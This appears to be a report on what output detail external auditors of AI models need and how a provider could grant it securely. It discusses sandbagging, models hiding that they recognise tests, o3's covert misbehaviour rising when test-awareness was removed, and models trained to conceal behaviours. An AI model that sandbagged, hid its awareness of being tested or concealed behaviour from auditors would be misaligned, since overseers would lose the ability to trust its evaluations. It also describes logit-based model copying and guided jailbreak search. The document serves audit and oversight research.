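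No fixed gap in logits corresponds to five percentage points, so the researchers also had to choose a separate threshold for logits. Adding 1 to a logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. If the logit threshold was stricter than the 0.05 rule, auditors would catch violations sooner and find it harder to clear fair models. Both happened on the ACS data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a stricter threshold from a real advantage of logits. An auditor could still use logits as a quick screen, but would need labels to confirm a breach of a rule about decisions.

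Labels also worked well when the auditor used the whole query budget. With 4,000 queries per audit, or one for everyone available if the pool was smaller, the auditor reached the right verdict in 95% to 100% of runs. At Amazon's 2016 price, 4,000 predictions cost 40 cents, so the 1,641 queries that logits saved on the larger ACS network would have cost about 16 cents. The saving matters more when the provider sets a tight query budget or each test case takes effort to prepare.

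### Measuring ability with fewer questions

Log-probabilities similarly make tests of a language model's abilities more efficient. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so a test score depends partly on luck. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7. An auditor who sees that probability can record 0.7 instead of the 1 or 0 they would record from a single answer, which removes the luck from the score.

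Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much this helps. The uncertainty in an average score has two sources:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance from sampling) / number of questions

Miller's example is a test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance from sampling is 1/6. Using the probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question removes the 1/6, two-thirds of the total. On a test of 300 questions, this reduces the standard error from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7. An auditor with only one answer per question would need 900 questions to be as precise.

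An auditor who sees only text can get most of this benefit by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Ten would lower the standard error on the 300-question test to 1.8 points, almost as low as with probabilities, but the auditor would need 3,000 answers instead of 300.

Repeating a query works less well for finding rare answers. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a dangerous answer, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With token probabilities, the auditor could detect it in one query, provided that the answer is a single token, the auditor knows which token to look for and the service returns that token's probability.

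Miller advises against removing the luck by switching off the randomness, because making the model always give its most likely answer can change the score. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test ranges evenly across the questions from one-third to certainty. It scores 67% on average with randomness but 75% without it, because it then correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one-half.

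Miller's method works only when the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise, the auditor has to run each question repeatedly to see how much the answer varies with the reasoning. Restoring log-probabilities for auditors would therefore not remove the need for repeated runs on GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons.

### Finding planted flaws in clinical models

Fairness and ability tests start with a known question, but auditors also have to look for faults they cannot specify as exactly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could find such faults through queries alone. They trained eight models on the records of stroke patients from a large international trial, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each, giving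 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

Each flawed copy had one of three faults. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom. Some reversed a known risk factor, so that being unconscious, for example, lowered the predicted risk. The rest predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The subgroup fault lowered the log-odds (the logit, in a model with two possible outcomes) by 1.0, which reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

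OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could write and run code, but the only information its code could get from the clinical model was the model's log-odds for invented patients. Before the audits began, Liu and Yang set the rules that a program later used to judge the reports.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three misses were all on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first. A conventional script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

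The audits also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, and 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem. An auditor can test each claim with more queries, so false alarms take time to rule out but need not end up in the verdict. A larger caveat is that the high detection rate came from a test in which the instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the three kinds of problem and most of the planted flaws were large. The test does not show how often GPT-6 Astra would find a fault of an unexpected kind.

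Access to the weights added little. When Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra see all the weights of the two clean neural networks, its written description of each network explained 95.1% of the variation in the network's log-odds, compared with 94.7% when it could only send queries. In their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models with a calculation tool audited simulated clinical networks of up to 38,401 weights just as well without seeing the weights.

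Liu and Yang did not repeat the audits with less detailed outputs, so the study shows that log-odds were enough but not that they were necessary. An exact probability would have worked as well, because anyone can convert it into log-odds. Hospitals that use a risk calculator usually want the probability, so an auditor tier for such a model might add only decimal places. Probabilities rounded to whole percentages would still have shown a drop from 50% to 27%, but a drop from 1% to 0.4% would have been hard to measure.

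The audits also produced something close to stolen copies of the clinical models, because an accurate description of a model this small is also a working copy. GPT-6 Astra had to describe each model as a formula, and these formulas explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the log-odds across all 32 models. A typical formula had 128 terms, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

### Three levels of access for testing language models

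Evaluators of large language models ask for a wider range of outputs and controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into three access levels for testing dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. The levels combine access to the model with background information and time.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
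|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Text and raw reasoning | Log-probabilities, responses of safety filters | Full logits, activations and gradients |
| Control of the model | Versions without safety training or filters, versions from earlier in training | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method | Fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct tests of the filters |
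| Information | System prompt, summary of training topics, list of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large gains in ability | The largest gains, or when the release depends on the result |

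The levels reflect common practice and the authors' reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, not how much each output helps someone copy the model. Raw reasoning is at the lowest level, although Anthropic now withholds it from every customer and DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly tried to reconstruct it. Log-probabilities are a level higher because they expose internal numbers. Full logits are higher still, but separating the two protects less than it seems to, since either can reveal a model's hidden dimension. The number of values the service returns matters more than whether they are log-probabilities or logits.

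Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, but they consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies, given ordinary safeguards such as confidentiality agreements. They also point out that log-probabilities could partly make up for short deadlines, since evaluators who have them need fewer samples for a precise result. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week to test it.

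### Inability, refusal and deliberate underperformance

When a model gives a useless answer to a question about building a weapon, it may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to help, or it may have detected that it is being tested and be hiding what it can do. The last possibility, known as sandbagging, matters most to a safety auditor, but the visible answer can look the same in all three cases.

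Raw reasoning can show whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. If the reasoning text contains a correct method and then a decision to leave it out, the auditor knows that the low score does not reflect the model's ability. Charnock and colleagues list this among the benefits of showing evaluators raw reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such text. A summary is less useful because it can easily omit a single sentence, such as "this looks like a test", that may settle the question.

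Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from a company that tests models for deception, describes an experiment in which Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who could only read the raw reasoning could have noticed these passages, but would have needed to edit them to show that they changed the model's behaviour.

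Reading a model's reasoning also misses whatever the model does not write down. Anthropic searched the activations of its Mythos Preview model (the internal numbers a model computes while it processes text) for signs that the model recognised a test. Apollo Research reports that these signs appeared without any mention in the text 6.5% of the time, while the model wrote about being in a test 0.8% of the time. The 6.5% is an estimate, because methods for reading activations also make mistakes. Even so, auditors cannot conclude that a model did not recognise a test just because its reasoning never mentions one.

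### How far outputs alone can take an audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have black-box access, meaning they can query a system and see its answers, but often don't need access to the whole development process. An answer to a query is direct evidence of what the system does, whereas the effect of source code or training records is open to dispute. A query-based test also remains valid when the developer changes the model's design, and one auditor can apply it to many companies. Cen and Alur treat log-probabilities as a possible supplement when ordinary answers don't provide enough information.

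Companies have an interest in arguing that auditors don't need direct access to their systems. In 2021, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated.

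More recent evidence gives it some support, at least for language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best three tools used no internal data and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Every tool that read or changed the model's activations did worse than these three, and one reduced the rate to 22.3%.

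The three successful tools did not need more detailed outputs either. They sent the model many varied and unusual inputs. One wrote the opening words of the model's reply, another had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and another gave it plain text to continue. A provider might help auditors more by letting them send such inputs than by returning log-probabilities. However, the tools' advantage largely disappeared on the models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a more capable investigator might get more out of activations.

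Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to see more than a model's final answers. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can miss a fault that appears only after a rare trigger. An auditor who sees only final answers also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who learns the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. A model may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

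Log-probabilities solve few of these problems. Casper and colleagues list 14 evaluation techniques and the access each requires. Four need only ordinary queries. Five need gradients, activations or fine-tuning, and four need information from outside the model, such as training data or source code. Log-probabilities make only one more technique possible, a guided search for prompts that break the model's safeguards. The auditor tries many rewordings of a forbidden request and keeps those that make the first word of a harmful answer slightly more likely, even while the model is still refusing. This count doesn't measure how useful each technique is, but it does show that log-probabilities are a small step compared with what these critics want.

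Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least the model's raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. Fine-tuning matters because safety training may suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, and brief further training can bring it back. Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from wider access, but the Mythos Preview figures came from Anthropic.

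Even detailed outputs cannot answer questions about a model's history. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would undermine its developer's control: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during use inside the company, and the developer would detect reasoning about it. An auditor with detailed outputs can examine the second claim and part of the fourth, but the first requires training records and the third requires logs of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators to have the same access as employees. For training records, Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine the sensitive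 material and report only the conclusion.

Cen and Alur propose deciding what an audit must establish before deciding how much access it requires. On the evidence so far, the minimum for common audit questions is:

| Audit question | Least detailed output that can answer it | What more detail would add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model approve men and women at similar rates? | Labels | Scores or logits sometimes save queries, but measure a different gap |
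| Does it approve qualified men and women at similar rates? | Labels, if the auditor knows who is qualified | Scores helped with two compliant networks; logits did not |
| How well does a model do on a multiple-choice test? | Text, with several answers per question | Log-probabilities save queries if the model answers without reasoning |
| How well does a language model predict a given text (perplexity)? | Log-probability of each token | Nothing |
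| Does a clinical model misjudge a group of patients? | Confidence scores, exact ones for small errors | Weights added little in Liu and Yang's tests |
| Did a language model fail, refuse or hold back? | Raw reasoning, if the model writes down its intention | Activations may show what the text omits |
| Does a model recognise tests without mentioning it? | None; the auditor needs activations | |
| Could further training bring back a dangerous ability? | None; the auditor needs fine-tuning | |
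| Did training reward deception? | None; the auditor needs training records | |

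## How an auditor is identified and the detailed outputs are switched on

Before a provider sends anyone raw reasoning or log-probabilities, it has to link a real person to an account, and the account to a list of permitted outputs. Suppose Silva, an auditor at a small testing firm, wants to find out whether a language model deliberately underperforms on dangerous tasks. She needs the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers don't receive.

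### The person, the firm and the link between them

The provider, or a company it hires, first checks that Silva is who she claims to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines for such checks, known as SP 800-63. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets three levels of proof:

| Level | Evidence from the applicant | How the checker links it to the applicant |
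|---|---|---|
| 1 | One document, which may be only "fair" | For example, a code sent to a confirmed address, or a comparison of faces |
| 2 | One "fair" and one "strong" document, two "strong" ones, or one "superior" one | A comparison of faces by software or a person, a mailed code, or a login to a digital identity |
| 3 | Same as level 2 | An on-site session with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric sample |

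An employee card can count as fair evidence of identity. A passport with a chip can count as superior evidence, but only if the checker verifies the issuer's digital signature. Without that check, the passport counts as strong evidence at most.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original government-issued ID from a supported country, photographed with the applicant's own device, and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and company badges. One photographed document would not meet NIST's evidence requirement for level 2, because a photograph cannot confirm the signature on a passport's chip. NIST wrote its levels for US government services, so OpenAI can ask for less, but a provider that shares raw reasoning might want a second document.

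A good forgery can defeat the identity check, and so can a person who lets someone else use their identity. NIST requires the checker to send a notice to a confirmed address after every successful check, which gives a victim of impersonation a chance to find out.

The provider also checks that Silva's firm exists. OpenAI asks for the legal name, the registered address, a tax or registration number if needed, and a description of what the organisation does. It may compare these details with official records and screen the applicant for legal and other risks. A shell company with proper paperwork could pass these checks. An informal research group with no legal identity would have to apply through a university or another registered body.

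Silva must then show that she acts for the firm. OpenAI may ask for proof that she has authority to complete the verification. This check catches a stranger who has copied the firm's details from a public register, but is weaker against an employee who applies without the firm's knowledge. The proof also goes out of date when Silva changes jobs, and the provider will learn of that only if she or the firm reports it.

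OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and it may block people who try to verify more. Under such a rule, spreading a copying campaign over 24,000 verified accounts, the number of accounts Anthropic reported in February 2026, would require the IDs of 24,000 people. The rule also restricts honest auditors. If Silva has already verified her personal account, a colleague has to verify her firm's.

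### What OpenAI's check has unlocked

OpenAI has used this check to control how much detail customers see. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's forum, describes the access rules for the o3 and o4-mini models when they came out in April 2025. Unverified customers in the lower three of OpenAI's five usage tiers could not use the models at all. Unverified customers in the top two tiers could use them but could not get streamed summaries of the reasoning. For these larger customers, verification worked like an output tier, adding a field to the responses of a model they already had.

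The requirement also applied to later models. A developer who asked GPT-5 for a summary received an error message that the organisation "must be verified to generate reasoning summaries", and posted it in *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?*, a thread on another company's forum. A reply about GPT-5.2 in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed the rule for the GPT-5 family. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* said only that developers "may need" to verify before requesting summaries from the latest models. The November rules refer only to "certain products, features, models, or programs", so they leave open whether the GPT-6 models have the same requirement.

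Passing the check would not give Silva what she needs, because OpenAI's June guide rules out showing customers the raw reasoning. OpenAI also warns that some features need a separate review even after verification.

OpenAI's trusted-access programmes work this way. Since August 2026, OpenAI has given approved users of Daybreak Blue, the lower level of its computer-security programme, general-purpose models for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red requires separate approval. It adds models trained for tasks closer to an attack, such as penetration testing and checking that an exploit works, for use on systems whose owners have authorised the work. The life-science programme admits whole organisations, whose authorised users can use it for internal research.

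These programmes give users in higher tiers, such as Daybreak Red users, a model that will do more. Silva wants the same model everyone else uses, but with more of its output visible. A provider could reuse the application forms and reviewers for an auditor tier, but would have to build the controls on output detail separately.

### Complaints about the check

Many developers objected to giving an identity document and a face scan to Persona, the outside company that ran OpenAI's identity checks in 2025. The opening post of *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* quotes Persona's privacy policy, which allowed the company to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last contact with it. The poster inferred that Persona kept the documents indefinitely and pointed out that OpenAI could retrieve them. Another user, who was not a lawyer, argued that the check might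 break European data-protection law because consent to biometric processing is hardly free when there is no other way to get the service. The thread doesn't settle that question. As alternatives, NIST's level 2 allows a human comparison of faces or a code sent by post, though NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the post.

Others could not get through the check. One user's first attempt failed because the photograph of a driving licence was blurry. The link for trying again had expired, and clicking "refresh" produced the same expired link. Persona referred another user back to OpenAI, whose support team had not replied for days. We can infer little from these accounts about how often the check failed, because people rarely start a thread when it succeeds.

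OpenAI's current rules still offer little help to applicants who are refused. Staff cannot override a result, and the company does not explain decisions further, although some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require login services to provide an easy-to-find complaints procedure and to assess whether it resolves problems. A customer who is refused without explanation can often buy from a competitor, but an auditor who has to examine this particular model cannot switch to another. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had rejected a critic because of a blurry photograph or because of their past criticism.

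The list of supported countries excludes some people regardless of their qualifications. A foreign auditor living in a supported country may still have a usable document, because OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, but an auditor living elsewhere may not.

The developer who wrote the opening post also doubted that the check stops serious copying, since a well-funded competitor could pay people to pass it, or use stolen accounts or keys. That is right, though the check still makes each account more expensive and gives the provider someone to hold responsible. It cannot show what the person will do with the outputs.

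### A purpose, a role and an agreement

Next, Silva explains why she needs the detail. The US Federal Reserve has a useful model for such requests, in its rules for sharing confidential supervisory information, the non-public material produced by its supervision of banks. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, another government agency that wants this information must specify what it wants, why it cannot get it from the bank or another source, and the legal purpose it will serve. The agency must also promise not to pass the information on without permission.

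Silva could apply in the same form. She would request the raw reasoning of one named model, because a summary may leave out the evidence, and specify the one test she will use it for. A reviewer can turn that request directly into permissions. If she asked for access for "safety research" instead, the reviewer would have no way to decide later whether a query was out of scope. Her stated purpose could still be false, and the reviewer can check it against little besides her past work and the client who hired her. A later section covers who should review applications and by what criteria.

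Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the same Federal Reserve rules as a precedent for sorting auditors by role. They propose two tiers for auditors who work for an AI company or under contract to it:

| Tier | What the auditor may see | How |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist auditors | Governance documents, policies, staff and finance records | Read-only, through the company's ordinary systems |
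| Technical evaluators | Model weights, records of attacks by testers, results of dangerous-capability tests, investigations of security incidents | In an isolated environment with no outside network and no way to export data |

Each person gets only the access their role requires. Gomez and colleagues also suggest limiting how long access lasts and how many queries it allows. They cite OpenAI, which let Apollo Research read the raw reasoning of o3 and o4-mini under such limits. Silva wants something close to that arrangement. She needs more than the generalists, who see no model outputs, but much less than the evaluators, who may see the weights.

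The comparison with banking supports restricting access by role and purpose, but it provides no model for tiers of access. A bank may show confidential supervisory information to its auditors whenever their work calls for it, and the rules do not grade auditors by technical skill. Banking also differs in that the Federal Reserve, which owns the information, is not being audited, whereas an AI company would decide how much its own auditors may see.

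The two cases also differ over signed agreements. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) dropped a proposal that auditors sign specific agreements before seeing the material. It could do so because federal regulation already forbids anyone who holds the information to misuse it or pass it on. An AI provider has no such regulation to rely on, so it needs a contract that states what Silva may store, when she must delete it and what she may publish. The banking rules do require an auditor's contractors to sign an agreement with the auditor, and a similar clause would also suit AI providers. Without one, Silva could send raw reasoning to a freelance analyst who had signed no agreement. A contract that forbids her to describe what she saw would be too strict, because she could not publish the evidence for her findings.

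The provider then records the result as a policy that software can apply. An invented example with four roles might be:

| Role | Permitted fields | Query cap | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Answer, reasoning summary | Ordinary rate limits | None |
| Approved researcher | The same, plus the log-probability of each chosen token | 20,000 a month | 6 months |
| External auditor | The same, plus log-probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens and raw reasoning | 50,000 per audit | End of the audit, or 90 days if sooner |
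| Regulator | The same, plus full logits for a named test | Set for each test | End of the test |

The caps are based on the attacks described earlier. At 1,000 tokens per query, the researcher's monthly allowance is 20 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of what Ellis and colleagues needed to estimate a large model's hidden dimension from chosen-token log-probabilities. The auditor's 50,000 queries would cover twelve fairness audits of 4,000 queries each. The policy reserves full logits for specific tests because they reveal the hidden dimension quickly. It should also switch off logit bias for every role, since an auditor could otherwise use it to assemble full lists of values, 20 at a time.

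### Why an API key is not enough

Silva's testing program must send a credential with each request, usually an API key, which is a long secret string. The server checks that the string is valid but cannot tell who sent it, so anyone who obtains the key has Silva's access. Keys leak easily, and WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), from a company that sells login software, lists malicious browser extensions and careless logging among the ways this happens.

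One remedy is to make the credential expire quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a system in which a customer's identity service confirms a program's identity and OpenAI then issues the program a short-lived access token. The customer no longer has to store a permanent key. Anyone with a stolen token can still use it until it expires.

Another way to protect the token is to make it useless without a second secret that is never sent with it. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (the internet standard RFC 8705, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes one way to do this. On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate, a file that links an identity to a cryptographic key. With mutual TLS, Silva's computer also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The login server ties the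 token to that certificate, and the AI service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different one.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get similar protection without certificates. For every request, Silva's program signs a short message containing the address it is calling, the time and a unique number. The server checks the signature against the key tied to the token. A thief who intercepts a request cannot alter the signed message for use in a new request, and the server can reject an exact repeat because it has already seen the number.

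Both methods depend on the private key staying on Silva's computer. If she keeps it in an ordinary file, malware can copy it along with the token. A login device that never releases its key prevents this, and NIST requires one at the highest of its three login levels. At that level, the user must also enter a password, or unlock the device with a PIN or a fingerprint, and must log in again within 12 hours. The login must resist phishing, so that nothing entered on a fake login page can be used on the real one. NIST also excludes keys that synchronise between a person's devices, because those keys must be copyable. Its lowest level accepts a password alone and recommends a new login every 30 days.

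| Credential | What a thief needs | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The key | Until it expires or the provider cancels it |
| Short-lived token | The token | Until it expires, often within an hour |
| Token tied to a certificate or key | The token and the private key | The same |
| Hardware login | The device and its PIN, fingerprint or password | Up to 12 hours per login at NIST's top level |

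Silva cannot touch a security device 50,000 times, so she would combine the methods. She logs in with the device, and her program receives a short-lived token tied to her computer's key. A test that runs for several days needs either a new login every 12 hours or a separate credential for the machine.

OpenAI already sells most of the components needed to identify an auditor. Customers have been able to allow access only from listed internet addresses since October 2025, and to use mutual TLS as a standard feature since August 2026. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether its mutual TLS ties each token to a certificate, as RFC 8705 describes. Customers choose these protections for their own security. In an auditor tier, a stolen credential would expose the provider's secrets more than the auditor's, so the provider would have to make the protections compulsory.

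### The first query

When Silva's program sends its first question, a gateway in front of the model looks up her role, permitted fields, remaining queries and expiry date. It must take all of this from her credential and the provider's records, not from the prompt. Otherwise a customer could get the detailed outputs by typing "I am an approved auditor".

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, tested a check of this kind on a related problem. They added extra components to an open language model and allowed only authorised requests to use them. The account data had to contain an exact value of true, and the system refused access if the entry was missing, misnamed or stored as the text "true". They then ran 64 scenarios meant to break the check, including prompts that imitated a privileged user, batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests, and attempts to reuse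 stored work from an authorised request. The extra components did not run in any of the 96 resulting cases where the system should have refused access. The result assumes that an attacker can write any prompt but cannot change the software or the account data.

Huang and Singh also put a similar gate in front of a more conventional add-on. When the gate refused access, parts of the add-on still ran 1,225 times, about 0.04% as often as when it allowed access. They found this by attaching counters to the add-on itself. A provider should likewise test an output tier by inspecting the responses that leave its servers, because the gateway's own records could show a refusal even when a restricted field is still sent.

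After the model answers, a filter assembles Silva's response, either by deleting the fields she may not see from the complete output or by copying only the fields she may see. Deleting is riskier because if engineers later add a field, such as an uncertainty score for each token, every customer receives it until someone remembers to block it. The service must also filter stored responses each time it reuses them, or a customer who repeats Silva's prompt might receive her log-probabilities.

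Filtering out a field does not remove the same information elsewhere. The example response in OpenAI's guide withholds the reasoning text but reports its length, 1,024 tokens. Length alone reveals little, but it varies with how much work the model did.

### Logs, expiry and revocation

The provider logs each call so that it can enforce the cap and investigate misuse. Gomez and colleagues want companies to record everything an evaluator does in the isolated environment, except passwords and other credentials. But complete logs would let the developer see every question an outside auditor asks, making it easy to patch only the tested answers. The provider could instead record only the time, the fields it returned and the number of tokens, and leave the prompts with a third party. Copying attempts would then be harder to recognise, because the pattern of questions is part of the evidence. Logs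 that contain raw reasoning are also a second store of the material the tier is meant to protect.

Access should end when the audit does, or earlier if Silva leaves the firm. Setting an expiry date is safer than relying on someone to remember to tell the provider. Since September 2026, OpenAI's customers have been able to set expiry dates on new keys and impose a maximum lifetime, but the maximum applies only to keys created after it is set. A provider that introduced expiry for auditors in the same way would also have to find and cancel their older keys.

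Revocation is for emergencies, such as a leaked credential, and it may not take effect at once. According to the error message about reasoning summaries, new access could take up to 15 minutes to reach all of OpenAI's systems. If cancelling access took as long, a thief sending ten queries a second could send 9,000 before being cut off. Roughly 5,000 short prompts can be enough to reveal a model's hidden dimension from full logits, so the gateway needs a limit on queries per minute as well as a cap for the whole audit.

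## Leaked credentials, dishonest insiders and pooled accounts

Giving auditors detailed outputs that are withheld from the public makes it possible again for anyone who obtains those outputs to use them to copy the model. An attack that uses scores or logits works equally well from an auditor's account, an accomplice's account or a stolen login. Limiting access to auditors still reduces the number of people who could carry out such an attack. A provider that stops returning log-probabilities to the public and gives them to 50 auditors has 50 accounts to protect. How much this reduces the risk depends on the ways the outputs can reach an attacker and on how few of them the attacker needs.

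### Stolen keys and hacked firms

The simplest leak occurs when someone posts a key in public. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had posted a private API key on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed keys, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including unreleased versions of the Grok chatbot. Some of the models appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, so GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, which told it to report the problem through the company's bug-bounty programme. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

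In July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the code was removed soon after a security researcher alerted Elez, but the key still worked, so anyone who had already copied it could have kept using it. Neither case involved an auditor, and neither report mentions anyone copying a model. If an auditor tier had required only an API key, a similar leak of that key would have exposed logits and raw reasoning.

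An attacker can also break into the auditor's firm or one of its suppliers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the think tank RUSI, describes such an attack on Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records. In 2025 attackers stole Drift's access tokens, took large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and more keys. An auditing firm is an attractive target too, because its computers may hold credentials for several AI developers. A hardware key for Silva's login does not protect a token that her firm has given to a supplier.

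### Contractors, rivals and the provider's staff

In April 2026 a contractor reportedly used legitimate access to Anthropic's other models to reach a restricted one, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered it only to eight named companies and about 40 other organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

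Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes the Bloomberg report at length, explains how the group got access. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed the format of earlier models' online addresses, and the group used it to guess the address of Mythos. To avoid attention, the members asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites.

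The evidence of unauthorized access is good but incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the group's account. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic did not confirm the access, but said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the activity had gone further.

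This is the closest known case to a dishonest auditor, but the contractor evaluated models for a vendor and was not an independent auditor. None of the coverage mentions logits, raw reasoning or copying. No publicly documented case involves an independent auditor leaking a model's detailed outputs, but this is weak reassurance because few auditors have had access to such outputs.

If the reports are right, a login meant for some models also worked on another, and the user needed only an address that outsiders were not supposed to know. The gateway for an auditor tier therefore has to check permission for each model as well as for each output field.

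Auditors can also pass on information without stealing anything. Suppose Silva's firm audits one developer in March and advises a competitor in June. She may have learned from the raw reasoning how the first model breaks down difficult problems, and she will still know this when she advises the competitor. Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete clauses in contracts. A strict clause would limit evaluators' experience, which they gain by testing many models (the UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 between 2023 and 2025). A developer could instead require the firm to assign different people to competing clients, but it would have to trust the firm to stop them from sharing what they learn.

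An auditor tier adds least to the risk from dishonest insiders, because the provider's own staff can reach logits and raw reasoning whether or not auditors can. In one alleged case of insider theft, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with economic espionage over information about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. The tier does create one new opportunity, since an employee who reviews applications could approve an accomplice or raise the accomplice's query cap. If every approval needed the agreement of two employees, both would have to be dishonest to approve an accomplice.

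### Files that outlast the audit

Suppose Silva runs an evaluation of 1,000 tasks, and the model writes 500 tokens for each. With full logits, she receives 500,000 lists of numbers, each with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each logit takes two bytes, the lists fill 100 gigabytes. Her firm may keep them on its disks for years, and anyone who finds them can use them without a login.

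Hurel and colleagues describe how a contractor exposed such files by leaving a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and nobody appears to have misused it. Providers also accumulate files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million stored transcripts after an outside partner's misconfigured tests gave models internet access.

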